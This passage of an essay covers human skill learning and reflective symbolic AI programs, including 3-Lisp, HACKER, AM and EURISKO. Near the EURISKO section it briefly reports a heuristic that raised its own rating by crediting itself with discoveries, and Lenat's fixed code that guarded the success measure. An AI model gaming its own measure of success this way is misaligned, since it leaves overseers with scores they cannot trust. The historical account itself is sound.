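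Two experiments tested this. In the first, 38 students each had two blocks of 30 turns and met between 9 and 28 different situations in the first block. They improved only slightly, from about 7.6 turns on target in the first block to 9.1 in the second, which could have been chance. Across both experiments, good controllers did tend to meet fewer situations, and people who met more tended to answer more questions, though only under certain conditions.

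A low score on the questions therefore does not show that a person could not describe anything they had learned. A player might have worked out that 900 workers keep the factory at 9,000 tons, and be able to say so, yet fail every question about an output of 3,000.

Berry and Broadbent found that practice improved people's control of the system but not their answers to questions about it. This still suggests that people can improve without a general description of the system. A player might remember that 700 workers produced the right output the last time it stood at 5,000 tons, and hire 700 again. He could state each of these memories, so his skill would not be tacit in any strong sense. But it would be a collection of special cases, much like the skill the Dreyfus brothers described, and it could grow without his ever forming a rule.

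### Learning without remembering

The psychologist Brenda Milner studied a patient, known as H.M., who forgot events soon after they happened, following surgery on both temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. He could not have remembered a description of a skill from one day to the next. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done it before.

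Neuroscientists have often taken this to show that skill does not depend on knowing facts. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) disagree in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They point out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time and could use them. They also describe a later study by Roy and Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could figure out without an explanation. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only because somebody explained them again each day.

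Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a motor skill combines knowing which action to perform with motor acuity, the ability to perform it precisely and smoothly. Practice improved H.M.'s acuity, but he could not retain the knowledge. A tennis player with his amnesia would need somebody to keep explaining what a racket is and what the point of the game is.

This is a good reason to deny that H.M. acquired a whole skill without knowing any facts. But the instructions do not explain why he improved, since he had them on the first day too, when he did worse. Presumably he was told to trace the star, but not how to correct his hand movements for the mirror. He got better at making those corrections without being able to recall any description of them.

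### An improvement that made people worse

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) found that this kind of learning can even work against what a person is trying to do. They had 18 people move a cursor on a screen by rotating their wrists. Eight targets were arranged in a circle, 45° apart. On each turn, one target changed into a bull's-eye, and the person had to move the cursor straight from the centre to it.

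After people had practised normally, the researchers made the cursor travel 45° anticlockwise of the hand's direction. On a clock face, if a person moved towards a bull's-eye at 12, the cursor would go halfway between 10 and 11 instead.

After one group had made two errors like this, the researchers explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next target clockwise, at half past one, so that the rotation would bring the cursor back to 12 o'clock. Their errors immediately fell to almost nothing. But as they kept using the strategy, the cursor drifted further and further from 12 o'clock, towards half past one.

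Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation is that the brain predicts where each movement will take the cursor and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. In this case, the correction would have worked like this:

1. The person aims at half past one, and the brain sends the commands that would normally take the cursor there.
2. The brain also predicts that the cursor will arrive at half past one.
3. The cursor goes to 12 o'clock. The person has hit the bull's-eye, but the prediction was wrong by 45°.
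4. To reduce the prediction error, the brain adjusts the next movement so that the hand goes further clockwise.
5. Suppose that after several such adjustments the hand goes to two o'clock. The cursor now lands at half past twelve. The prediction error has fallen from 45° to 30°, but the person misses the bull's-eye by 15°.

By the measure that drove the correction, people were improving. By the measure they cared about, they were getting worse.

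Several results support this explanation. When the researchers told people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the bull's-eye, they missed by an average of 19°, rather than the 45° the rotation alone would have caused, so they had partly adapted to it. After the rotation ended, their movements erred in the opposite direction for some time. The same people also aimed at the neighbouring target when there was no rotation, and afterwards they returned to normal within one movement. Using the strategy was therefore not enough on its own to cause the lasting errors.

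A second group faced the rotation without being given a strategy. Over the first 24 movements they adapted at about the same rate as the first group, though they had adapted more by the end. Knowing about the rotation and having a plan to cancel it did not noticeably slow the first group's unconscious adaptation at the start.

In interviews afterwards, the people who had used the strategy said they were frustrated at getting worse. None of them realised that they were becoming more accurate relative to the neighbouring target. The psychologists St John and Shanks had objected to experiments that rely on such interviews, because people may be aware of something the questions do not ask about, as the players in the sugar factory may have been. Mazzoni and Krakauer replied that anyone deliberately steering the cursor towards half past one would have expected to miss 12 o'clock, but everybody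 was surprised to miss it.

This reply is convincing. The people in the experiment were partly aware, because they knew about the rotation and could see that they were missing. But if they had been correcting their movements on purpose, they would have done so in the opposite direction.

Researchers still disagree about which errors drive the unconscious part of the learning. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* proposes that conscious and unconscious learning both respond to errors in the task and compete with each other. Such a theory has to explain why the drift began while the cursor was still hitting the bull's-eye.

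### How much of the learning is deliberate?

Later experiments found a larger role for conscious strategies. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* supports Mazzoni and Krakauer's finding that unconscious learning can override a strategy, but concludes that people can correct the resulting errors by adjusting their strategy. For example, someone who sees the cursor drifting clockwise could start to aim less far clockwise.

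To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers began asking people before each movement where they were aiming. If somebody aims 30° clockwise of the target and the hand goes 42° clockwise, the researchers attribute the extra 12° to unconscious learning. They found that much of the improvement came from deliberate aiming, even when nobody had told people what strategy to use.

The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of learning add up to the whole. Chen and Taylor (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation* with 58 people, who each made 200 training movements with a 45° rotation. They then hid the cursor. To measure what people had learnt unconsciously, they told them on some movements to reach straight for the target without any strategy. On others, they told them to use whatever strategy they had developed. Comparing the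 two gave a separate estimate of the strategy's contribution.

Strategy and unconscious learning did not add up exactly to the total adaptation, whether or not people had been reporting their aim. But people who relied more on strategy showed less unconscious learning, so the two seem to compensate for each other. Chen and Taylor suggest that the mismatch could come from imprecise measurement, a further learning process, or a more complicated interaction between the two. Researchers therefore can't safely attribute all the adaptation that strategy doesn't explain to one unconscious process. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* argues that unconscious learning has separate mechanisms for choosing a movement and for carrying it out.

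Unconscious adaptation also has limits. According to *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation*, it makes only small, gradual changes and becomes much weaker if feedback arrives late, whereas a conscious strategy can make large changes to behaviour quickly. More practice does not seem to remove the limit. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five days in a row, and their unconscious adaptation still levelled off.

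People who have a strategy still need unconscious learning. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019), in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*, had people practise reaching towards imaginary targets, and then reach for real ones with the cursor rotated by 30°. The earlier practice helped only when the researchers pointed out that the same strategy would work in both tasks. People who knew this did better at first, but still had to adapt gradually.

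People can improve their movements in ways they cannot describe. But in these experiments, unconscious learning mostly kept a familiar movement accurate when conditions changed. A strategy was most useful for finding a new way to do the task, which unconscious learning did not provide.

### What knowledge adds to practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts improve through deliberate practice, in which they work towards a well-defined goal, get feedback, and gradually refine what they do. They need to know what to work on and how to recognise success, but this takes much less explicit knowledge than a full description of the skill. A violinist who keeps playing a high note flat can identify the note and practise that bar until it sounds right, without knowing how her hand finds the correct position.

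Stanley and Krakauer similarly think that athletes use knowledge to choose an action and then practise until they can perform it precisely. Their example is the Fosbury flop, in which a high jumper goes over the bar backwards. Athletes could not have arrived at it by refining an older technique. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, found their argument compelling.

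In "Motor Skill Depends on Knowledge of Facts", Stanley and Krakauer argue against Dreyfus, whose expert seems to them to play tennis the way the amnesic patient H.M. traced stars. But they don't think a person must be able to put knowledge of facts into words. They imagine a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can only show how by swinging his fists and saying that this is how you do it, and they count this as knowing a fact. That makes their view easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a learner needs an explicit description, since the boxer might go on improving without one.

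Describing a skill might even make people worse at it. The psychologists Flegal and Anderson found that it could make golfers putt worse, and Stanley and Krakauer cite research in which experts performed worse when they focused on each step. But *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, another putting study, found no harm from thinking aloud while putting, contrary to the hypothesis that skilled players would do worse.

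*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* examines how well people recognise fencing moves they have described. It notes that describing something seems to damage memory only when the material is highly perceptual and the person knows more by perception than she can put into words. A wine drinker who can tell two wines apart but has few words for the difference would be at risk, while a professional taster might not be.

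Describing a putt may be worth doing even when it makes the next one worse. A golfer who works out that she is moving her head might putt badly that afternoon but better for years afterwards. Experiments that measure performance straight after the description can't detect that later improvement.

### From people to programs

The human evidence contradicts the idea that any learner can improve only what it explicitly represents. Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment is the clearest case, because participants' explicit knowledge was correct and their improvement went against it. H.M. is also a good case if the claim is limited to the precision of his drawing.

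However, people can have an internal representation of a skill they cannot describe. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation, the brain has a model that predicts where the cursor will go, and it uses the prediction error to correct later movements. The person cannot inspect this model or reason about it, but it still represents the task. So the experiment shows that people can improve without a description they can think about, but not that they can improve without any internal model.

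Unlike people, who are born with brains that adapt, a program adapts only if somebody builds it to. A reflective program that can change itself only by editing the rules in its self-model could trace a star in a mirror a thousand times without improving, unless it found a rule to edit. H.M.'s progress at this task shows that there is another way to improve, but the program would need a separate process to improve that way.

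The reasons people struggle to describe their skills may not apply to programs. If surgeons lose track of their decisions because practice makes those decisions automatic, the cause lies in human memory and attention. A symbolic program can apply a rule a million times and still print it exactly. It can also describe itself without performing worse, because it can examine a copy while the original keeps running.

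Programs could still have the same trouble as the people whose cursor drifted. Suppose a program's metalevel chooses a sound strategy while a separate process adjusts the object level to reduce some other error. If the metalevel has no description of that process, it can detect only that the strategy's results are getting worse. It might then discard the strategy, when it should have changed which error the other process reduces.

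## What could a reflective symbolic program see and change in itself?

A metalevel can reason only about what its self-model describes, so the designers of a reflective program have to decide what to put in the model. John McCarthy, who invented the programming language Lisp, considered what such a program would need before anybody had built one. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, listed five requirements for a system that could develop intelligence of a human order:

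1. It can represent every kind of behaviour, for example by writing programs in a general-purpose language.
2. It can express interesting changes in its behaviour simply.
3. It can improve everything it does except the most routine parts, and in particular it can improve the way it improves.
4. It has some idea of partial success, because clear successes and failures on hard problems are too rare to learn from.
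5. It can write subroutines, which are pieces of program that it can reuse inside other procedures.

Any general-purpose programming language can represent every behaviour, but finding a useful one is hard. A machine could try out arbitrary programs, but McCarthy thought that interesting ones were extremely rare, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour often didn't correspond to a simple change in the code. He compared this to an animal whose genes were a set of blueprints, so that a mutation would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet.

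Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already learn in some ways. It adjusted the weight it gave to each factor when judging a position, and played differently when it reached a position it had lost from before. But Samuel had anticipated these kinds of change. McCarthy did not think any existing or proposed program could discover something as abstract as the opposition, a principle about which player will have to give way in an endgame. He thought a machine would most likely need a fairly simple way to represent an abstraction before it could discover one, and language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. From this he drew his best-known principle, that a program can learn something only if it is "capable of being told it".

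McCarthy therefore proposed the advice taker, a program that would reason from sentences in a logical language. In his example, a person sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program has sentences stating that the car is at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around the home and that one can drive around the county. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and then drive to the airport. The rules of thumb for choosing which sentences to reason from would also be sentences. A user could improve the program by telling it something, without needing to know much about how it works internally.

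Even on paper, the user could not change every part of the design. A short list of "standing orders" would direct the search for relevant sentences, and McCarthy expected this list to change only in major revisions of the program. Perhaps he counted it as routine, but how a program looks for relevant facts surely affects how well it learns, so the exemption for routine behaviour might cover something important.

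McCarthy's principle concerns what a program could be told, which is far more than anyone has told it. If its language can express the opposition, it might work out the opposition for itself. The principle therefore gives no reason to think that a program can improve only the parts of its competence that someone has already written down.

### Two hypotheses about knowledge

McCarthy's advice taker was a proposal, and he left open how a program's statements about its own reasoning would change that reasoning. Brian Cantwell Smith addressed this question in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). He began with two assumptions he found in other researchers' work.

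He called the more general one the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any intelligent machine contains structures that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that these structures help cause its behaviour through their form alone. For example, a machine that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded would contain a structure that we would read as "dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and that structure would help produce its answers about where dinosaurs lived. The reflection hypothesis extends this to self-knowledge. It holds that if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of it, the program can also reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures.

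Smith adopted both hypotheses because he thought they deserved attention, not because he was committed to them. He saw no reason to believe that all knowledge takes this form, and he was sceptical even of the weaker claim that somebody could build a machine whose knowledge did. His thesis therefore shows how to build a reflective program on these assumptions, but it is not evidence that every competence consists of representations.

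Smith also warned that a program made of representations may have no access to them. Lisp's interpreter, the part that executes programs, reads every symbol in a program, but the program as a whole may have no way to read any of them. Smith saw no more reason to expect a program to inspect what it was made of than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter.

### How 3-Lisp works

Smith built a version of Lisp called 3-Lisp, in which a program could examine and alter its own execution. Lisp was a convenient starting point because its programs are lists, which other Lisp programs can take apart and rebuild. *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming* (Demers and Malenfant, 1995) distinguishes introspection, in which a program observes its own state, from intercession, in which it modifies that state, and 3-Lisp allowed both.

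Suppose a program has to work out x + 1 and then double the result, and that x is 3. The programmer wraps x + 1 in a reflective procedure. When the program reaches this point, the procedure receives a description of three things:

- the expression, which is x + 1
- the environment, which records what each variable stands for, so here it records that x is 3
- the continuation, which is what the program will do with the result, so here it is the doubling

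The program returns 8 if the procedure changes nothing, 12 if it changes x to 5 in the environment, and 4 if it replaces the continuation with one that skips the doubling.

The procedure can do this because 3-Lisp's self-model is causally connected to the running program, so a change in either affects the other. Smith explained the idea with a canoeist who has fallen into a river. The canoeist works out that he should have leant downstream as he left an eddy. He has to remember what he was doing just before he capsized to reach this conclusion, and the conclusion is useless unless he leans downstream next time.

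Lisp programmers had long written Lisp programs that describe how Lisp runs. Such a description can be completely accurate and still have no effect on the Lisp running it. For example, changing a variable's value in the description leaves the real variable unchanged. Smith argued that programmers could not add a connection between the description and the running language if the language lacked one, and that the designer had to build it into the core.

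A procedure that examined its own environment and continuation would alter both by running. 3-Lisp avoids this by running the procedure one level up, as part of the program that executes the original program. That level has its own environment and continuation, which another reflective procedure can examine from the next level up, and so on without end. The computer never has to run infinitely many levels, because above a certain height each level would only run a standard copy of the one below. Demers and Malenfant note that a well-formed reflective program uses a finite number of levels each time it runs.

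A 3-Lisp program that reflects therefore gets an account of what it was doing a moment earlier, never of what it is doing at that instant. Smith compared this to two people who interrupt a conversation to define a disputed term, using other terms that they leave undefined for the moment. He accepted that a finite machine cannot make everything explicit at once, so some part of the program is always running undescribed. But people can go on to define the other terms, and a 3-Lisp program can likewise go up another level to describe any part of its execution that it has left undescribed.

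### Who chooses the concepts?

Environments and continuations belong to a theory of how Lisp works. Programmers use these ideas to explain what an ordinary Lisp program does, but the program has no such objects to handle. Other theories use different concepts, and the lambda calculus, a mathematical theory of functions on which Lisp draws, has no environments. Smith chose the standard account of Lisp as 3-Lisp's self-model, and acknowledged that another theory would have given programs different objects to examine. He thought that people, too, can reflect on themselves only by using some theory of themselves, and that the facts never settle which theory that should be.

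The theory Smith chose covers the full state of a computation, including where the program has got to, what every variable stands for and what remains to be done, but it doesn't cover the task. Smith's own example of a use for reflection was an electronics program that chose how to tackle a circuit based on the strategies available and its confidence in each. The expression, environment and continuation would let this program stop and switch strategies halfway through a repair, but they would not show which strategies tended to fail on which circuits. A programmer could add a record of those failures, but would first have to think of it.

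3-Lisp also cannot express assertions. A program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot state that x is 3. Smith therefore called 3-Lisp procedurally reflective rather than fully reflective. McCarthy's proposed advice taker, by contrast, would have held statements about how to reason, but he had not worked out how they would control a running program.

Both omissions follow from Smith's approach, not from bad design. Somebody has to write down a theory of the program, and the program then represents itself in the terms of that theory. Smith did not expect great skill to come automatically from the ability to reason about one's own reasoning.

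### A program with a hundred cases

An invented example shows how much harm a self-model's omissions could do. A garden centre has a program that diagnoses sick houseplants with if-then rules. The program tries the rules in the order staff added them and gives the diagnosis from the first rule that matches. Its self-model lists the rules but not their order. The program correctly diagnosed 70 of 100 plants whose real problems staff later established. The table breaks down the 30 errors.

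| Cause of error | Number of errors | Score after fixing these and all those above |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules | 12 | 82 |
| The order in which rules fire | 10 | 92 |
| Features that the program never records | 8 | 100 |

A metalevel that can edit only the rules seems unable to get past 82. If the designers also expose the order of the rules, the limit rises to 92. In Demers and Malenfant's terms, editing the rules takes structural reflection, which is access to a program and its data. Changing how the program runs through the rules takes behavioural reflection, which is access to the process that executes the program. They describe behavioural reflection as much harder to provide efficiently.

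However, the limit of 82 is not strict. Suppose that ordering errors arise because of these two rules, with the older one first:

- If the leaves are yellow, feed the plant.
- If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, water the plant less.

The program never uses the newer rule, because the older one matches every plant with yellow leaves. The metalevel could fix this by swapping the two rules, or by adding a condition to the older one so that it reads "if the leaves are yellow and the soil is not wet, feed the plant". Either change gives the same diagnosis for every plant.

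The same method works for any number of rules. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the conditions of the rules, numbered in the order in which the program ought to try them. The metalevel replaces the condition of rule k with:

Cₖ and not C₁ and not C₂ … and not Cₖ₋₁

No plant can now match more than one rule, so the order makes no difference. As long as rules may contain "not", a metalevel that only edits rules can fix all ten errors and reach 92. But these edits can clutter the rules, since a set of n rules may need up to n(n − 1)/2 extra conditions, which is 45 for ten rules and 4,950 for a hundred.

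The metalevel also doesn't need to identify the actual fault. If it has the right answer for a plant that the program wrongly fed, it can trace the mistake to the older rule and classify that rule as too broad. In a sense this is a misdiagnosis, since the older rule would have worked in second place. But narrowing the rule still corrects the mistake, so the program makes up for a fault in something its self-model does not represent by changing a rule that the self-model does represent.

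A similar trick might fix some of the last eight errors. If the staff record the date but never whether a plant stands over a radiator, a rule about crisp leaves in January could still catch some of the plants that the heating has dried out. But if two plants have identical records and different troubles, the program will give both the same diagnosis whatever its rules are, so it must get at least one wrong. This limit comes from missing information rather than a lack of self-knowledge, so even a program with a flawless description of itself would need somebody to record where the radiator is.

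All these figures are upper limits, because a change that corrects one of the 30 errors may make one of the 70 correct diagnoses wrong. A metalevel that can inspect the order of the rules may also replace it with a worse one.

### The argument in full

The case against reflective programs combines what Dreyfus claimed about experts with claims about programs that other people would have to supply:

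1. An expert's skill is know-how that is not a set of rules. (Dreyfus)
2. A program that runs on rules obtained from experts therefore lacks much of their skill. (Dreyfus)
3. A reflective program's self-model covers only what somebody has explicitly represented. (Added)
4. A program can improve only what its self-model covers. (Added)
5. A program cannot extend its self-model to cover the rest. (Added)
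6. Therefore, a reflective program can improve only the articulated part of its competence, and it will never acquire the skill that makes somebody an expert. (Conclusion)

The first half of the conclusion, that a reflective program is confined to the articulated part, follows from the added premises alone. Given those premises, it holds even if Dreyfus was wrong about experts and they all follow rules. His premises matter to the second half because they imply that the missing part is large and includes what is best in expert performance.

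Smith's work supports the claim that a program's self-model covers only what somebody has represented, at least when the designers first switch the program on. The claim that a program can improve only what its self-model covers has much less support. The houseplant program is a counterexample, though an invented one, because it corrected the effects of an order it could not represent.

A defender could adopt a narrower premise, that a program can improve something outside its self-model only through something inside it. The houseplant program satisfies this premise, but the premise sets no definite limit on performance. How much a program could improve would depend on how much of its behaviour the exposed parts can influence, and in the houseplant program they could make up for every ordering error.

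The claim that a program cannot extend its self-model needs separate evidence. When a 3-Lisp program goes up a level, it makes something implicit explicit, but always in terms of expressions, environments and continuations. A program that needed the concept of a strategy would have to form it from something else. McCarthy doubted that the programs of 1958 could discover such concepts, and he designed the advice taker because he hoped that later programs would. Neither he nor Smith argued that the obstacle they described was permanent.

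### Pitrat and fully declarative programs

Jacques Pitrat, a French pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that programs were better placed than people to know themselves. In *Artificial Beings* (2009), he points out that people cannot observe the state of their neurons or add new ones designed for a new task. Even a simple fact takes people time to use well. Pitrat knew that cars drive on the left in England, but he had to be careful every time he crossed a street there until he developed the right reflexes, which he then had to lose when he went home. A program, by contrast, adapts at once when a programmer swaps "right" and "left" in it.

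According to *Competence in Human Beings and Knowledge-Based Systems*, Pitrat also distinguished compiled knowledge, which comes with the way to use it, from declarative knowledge, which does not. "Look right before you step off the kerb" is compiled, while "Cars in England drive on the left" is declarative, and somebody can use it to cross a road, overtake a lorry or decide which side of the street to wait on for a bus. Correcting the declarative fact once changes all these decisions, whereas compiled knowledge needs a separate correction for each.

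On this view a program, unlike a person, could have all its knowledge in declarative form. It could then examine everything it knew, so its self-model would not have to leave any knowledge out.

Something would still have to apply the knowledge, because declarative knowledge does not include how to use it. The program could have more declarative knowledge about how to apply it, but for the reason Ryle gave, it must at some point act without consulting any more. This is a smaller problem for Pitrat than it may seem, because 3-Lisp shows that a program can have an accurate description of the process that runs it and can alter that process. The part that runs undescribed at any moment could be small and simple.

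Pitrat's view therefore does much to close the self-model gap, but it does not narrow the expert gap. Rewriting everything the houseplant program knows in declarative form would not add any of the things that a good gardener notices and the program misses. Pitrat accepted something close to Dreyfus's view of experts. He wrote that nobody can find out how human scientists work, because their most interesting processes are unconscious. He considered this a real difficulty because it left him without a model for designing an artificial scientist, although he did not think that a program had to work as people do. Sabah (2020), in *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, lists among Pitrat's basic ideas that some artificial cognitive abilities are out of reach for people, and some human ones are out of reach for machines. A program might be better than an expert while lacking most of what the expert knows,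 as MYCIN's thoroughness suggests.

Pitrat's own program, CAIA, had less self-knowledge than the theory allows. He worked on it for more than 20 years, through about 1,500 versions, intending it to become an artificial AI researcher. By his account, it ran for over a month at a time without help, solving problems and experimenting with new methods. It could find which instructions were at fault when something went wrong, and it analysed its experiments, but Pitrat had to correct the instructions and interpret the analyses. Being able to examine its instructions was evidently not enough for CAIA to work out how to correct them.

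### Reading code and describing a skill

A symbolic program can read every line of its own code, including the code that runs its rules. But, as with MYCIN's rules, having access to code is different from having a description of the skill that the code produces. A skill can therefore still be tacit to the program, and if a program can improve only what it explicitly represents, that limit could exclude such a skill.

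Smith's extreme example is the Lisp interpreter, which reads every symbol in 2 + 3 and returns 5 but responds only to the symbols' shapes. Nothing in it represents that "2" stands for the number two. A metalevel can do more with code, but how much more depends on the concepts it has for describing that code.

The houseplant program's code contains the two rules about yellow leaves and the instruction to try older rules first. A useful description of the program's skill would be that it misdiagnoses overwatering as a lack of nutrients. Nobody could learn this from the code alone, because whether a diagnosis is wrong depends on the plant. To discover it, the metalevel needs correct diagnoses for some plants and a way to find what the misdiagnosed cases have in common.

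A program also can't always find out what it does by checking every possible case. If the staff record 60 yes-or-no features of each plant, there are 2⁶⁰ possible records, or about 1.15 billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would take more than 36 years, and would then have an enormous list of diagnoses instead of a description of what the program does. Pitrat similarly said that anybody with the code and the data can in theory predict what his own programs will do, but in practice nobody has the time to carry out the steps. He added that readers can easily misinterpret a program of several hundred thousand instructions unless they wrote it.

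Even writing a program may not be enough to understand it. In the preface to his thesis, Smith wrote that he had 3-Lisp working a few weeks after he decided to build it, then spent the rest of the year trying to explain in plain English why it was the way it was. He estimated that the explanation took about ten times as much work as the program. 3-Lisp embodied a theory of what its expressions stand for, as distinct from what happens when the computer processes them, and he wrote that this theory was "initially tacit". He had expected writing a program to force its author to make his ideas explicit, as people often claim, but he came to disagree, because code has to specify what the computer does but can leave out the ideas that make the program coherent.

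Smith could read and change every line of the code, yet for months he could not fully describe what he had built. This is one man's recollection, and the theory was tacit only in the weak sense, since he eventually stated it. But if a programmer can be in this position, so can a program that reads its own code. Smith thought the same difficulty would hold up anyone trying to build a fully reflective language, because they would have to put a complete theory of the language inside it.

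The preface also gives the other side some support, because Smith made only one substantial change to 3-Lisp while working out his theory. He had written a working program before he could fully describe it, and the description hardly changed the program. Likewise, a metalevel with access to its code but no description of its skill could change a line, run the hundred cases again and keep the change if the score went up. McCarthy objected on the practical ground that so few of the possible changes would be any good.

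## What did self-improving symbolic programs actually change?

Each self-improving symbolic program of the 1970s and 1980s had some way of narrowing down which changes to try. Most worked on explicit descriptions of plans, concepts or decisions. Two, Soar and ACT*, turned experience into rules that they could run but not read, which counts against the argument that a program can improve only the competence it represents explicitly.

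### HACKER and its list of mistakes

Gerald Sussman built HACKER at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to model how practice improves a skill. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes the program, which solved problems about stacking toy blocks, one block at a time. HACKER had a library of procedures, each filed under the type of problem it solved. It first looked there for a procedure that fitted its problem, and wrote a new one if it found none.

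Suppose that blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and HACKER has to get A onto B and B onto C. It would learn to do this roughly as follows:

1. HACKER writes a procedure with one step for each goal: put A on B, then put B on C. It attaches notes that record the purpose of each step, and it has a rule that a block needs a clear top before it can move.
2. It runs the procedure and checks the results against the notes. It puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B.
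3. This undoes a goal that the notes mark as achieved. HACKER compares the failure with a list of bug types and finds a match: preparing for one goal has undone another.
4. The matching repair is to change the order, so HACKER puts B on C first and then A on B.
5. It stores the corrected procedure, along with a general warning that lets it catch the same mistake in later procedures before running them.

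HACKER could detect that taking A off B was a mistake only because its notes, unlike 3-Lisp's self-model, recorded the program's goals. The move is legal, and nothing in the instructions marks it as a mistake.

HACKER improved in all three relevant senses. It saved work by reusing procedures, solved problems it initially had no procedure for, and used stored warnings to write better procedures. But Sussman supplied the types of bug it could learn to avoid, and it could not add new ones.

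A planning problem called the Sussman anomaly shows the limits of repairing plans by changing their order. This time C starts on top of A, with B beside them on the table, and the goals are the same. If the program puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of the stack. If it starts with A, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to move B. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. This starts work on one goal, achieves the other, and then returns to the first. A planner that finishes each goal before starting the next cannot find this solution, whichever order it tries.

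The missing idea, interleaving goals, isn't tacit, since it can be explained in a sentence and later planning programs could do it. HACKER had trouble because its designer had left the idea out, not because nobody could have programmed it.

### AM, EURISKO and the choice of notation

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) searched for interesting mathematical concepts using heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics guided it towards promising topics and others evaluated what it found (Lenat and Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, 1984). AM represented each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts largely by modifying the code of old ones.

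One of its starting concepts was a test of whether two lists are identical. In simplified form, the test works like this:

- If both lists are empty, they are identical.
- If only one is empty, they are not.
- Otherwise, they are identical if their first items match and the rest of each list is identical.

Deleting one requirement, that the first items match, turns the test for identical lists into a test for equal length. The new test still steps through both lists one item at a time, but it no longer compares the items, so it checks only whether the lists end together. For example, "cat, dog" and "red, blue" fail the original test but pass the new one. The concept of equal length then leads to the idea of number.

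McCarthy had expected simple edits to code to be mostly useless, but Lenat and Brown thought AM had benefited from a lucky choice of notation. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that simple edits to a mathematical concept written in Lisp often produce another worthwhile concept.

AM still got stuck because it could not discover powerful heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat at first thought he could let AM study heuristics as one more field. But a heuristic in AM was a large block of Lisp code whose form was not closely related to its meaning, and editing it nearly always produced something useless.

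For AM's successor, EURISKO, Lenat therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of slots, with separate slots for the conditions for using it, the action to take and an estimate of its worth. A program that can change the action slot on its own might turn "if a warship design keeps winning, give it a larger gun" into "if a warship design keeps winning, give it more guns", which at least makes sense. A random edit to a page of code would probably just break it. EURISKO also stored the heuristics that edited other heuristics in slots, so it could change how it made changes.

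In 1981 EURISKO easily won a national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The journalist George Johnson reported that EURISKO had designed its fleet using principles it discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. Lenat told Johnson he had never played the game by hand, so he can hardly have been writing down a champion's skill. The win is good evidence that a program can contribute to strategies nobody gave it, but we can't separate EURISKO's contribution from Lenat's on the basis of one result.

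The program's ability to edit almost all of itself also caused trouble. One heuristic earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of heuristics responsible for valuable discoveries. Since the heuristics could have edited any ordinary safeguard, Lenat made a small amount of code that they could not change. Even the most open of these programs needed a fixed part, at least to keep its measure of success from being manipulated.

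These programs are evidence against the premise that a program cannot extend its self-model. AM did not start with its test for equal length but developed it as an explicit concept, which it could then examine and edit. This does not establish how far such a process can go. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

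### Learning from an explanation

AM tried changes and judged the results, whereas explanation-based learning works out in advance that a change is correct. An inductive program looks for what many examples have in common. According to *Explanation-based learning*, an overview of the method, an explanation-based program instead works out why a single example belongs to a category and turns the explanation into a rule.

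Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, gave a small case that shows what this adds. A program has two rules about objects, where "conic" covers circles and ellipses:

- If an object has wheels, it is fast.
- If an object is fast and conic, it is good.

Somebody shows the program a small circle on wheels. It applies both rules and proves that the object is good. It then looks back through the proof and keeps only the properties that the proof used. The object's size played no part, and being a circle mattered only because circles are conic. The program therefore learns:

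- If an object has wheels and is conic, it is good.

This rule also covers a large ellipse on wheels, although the program has never seen one. The program now reaches in one step a conclusion that used to take two. But the original rules already implied that such an ellipse was good, so the program has not learnt to recognise any object it would have got wrong before.

Rosenbloom and Aasman also had a program learn what "good" meant from examples. It started with no definition, but it had categories that classed wheeled and tracked objects as mobile and squares as regular polygons. After each example, it discarded every candidate definition that no longer fitted.

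| Example | Good? | Mobility required | Shape required | Size required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wheeled square | Yes | Wheeled, mobile or any | Square, regular, polygon or any | Large or any |
| Large tracked ellipse | Yes | Mobile or any | Any | Large or any |
| Large stationary rectangle | No | Mobile | Any | Large or any |

The program concluded that good objects must be mobile, because otherwise the rectangle would have been good too. Nothing it started with implied this. The conclusion could be false, since the real difference might be something the examples did not record, such as colour.

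The two methods can help each other. Suppose the next good example is a large wheeled circle. Comparing it with the earlier examples cannot show whether size matters, because they were all large. If the program also has the rules about fast and conic objects, it can prove that the circle would be good at any size, and so drop the size requirement.

### Getting faster and knowing more

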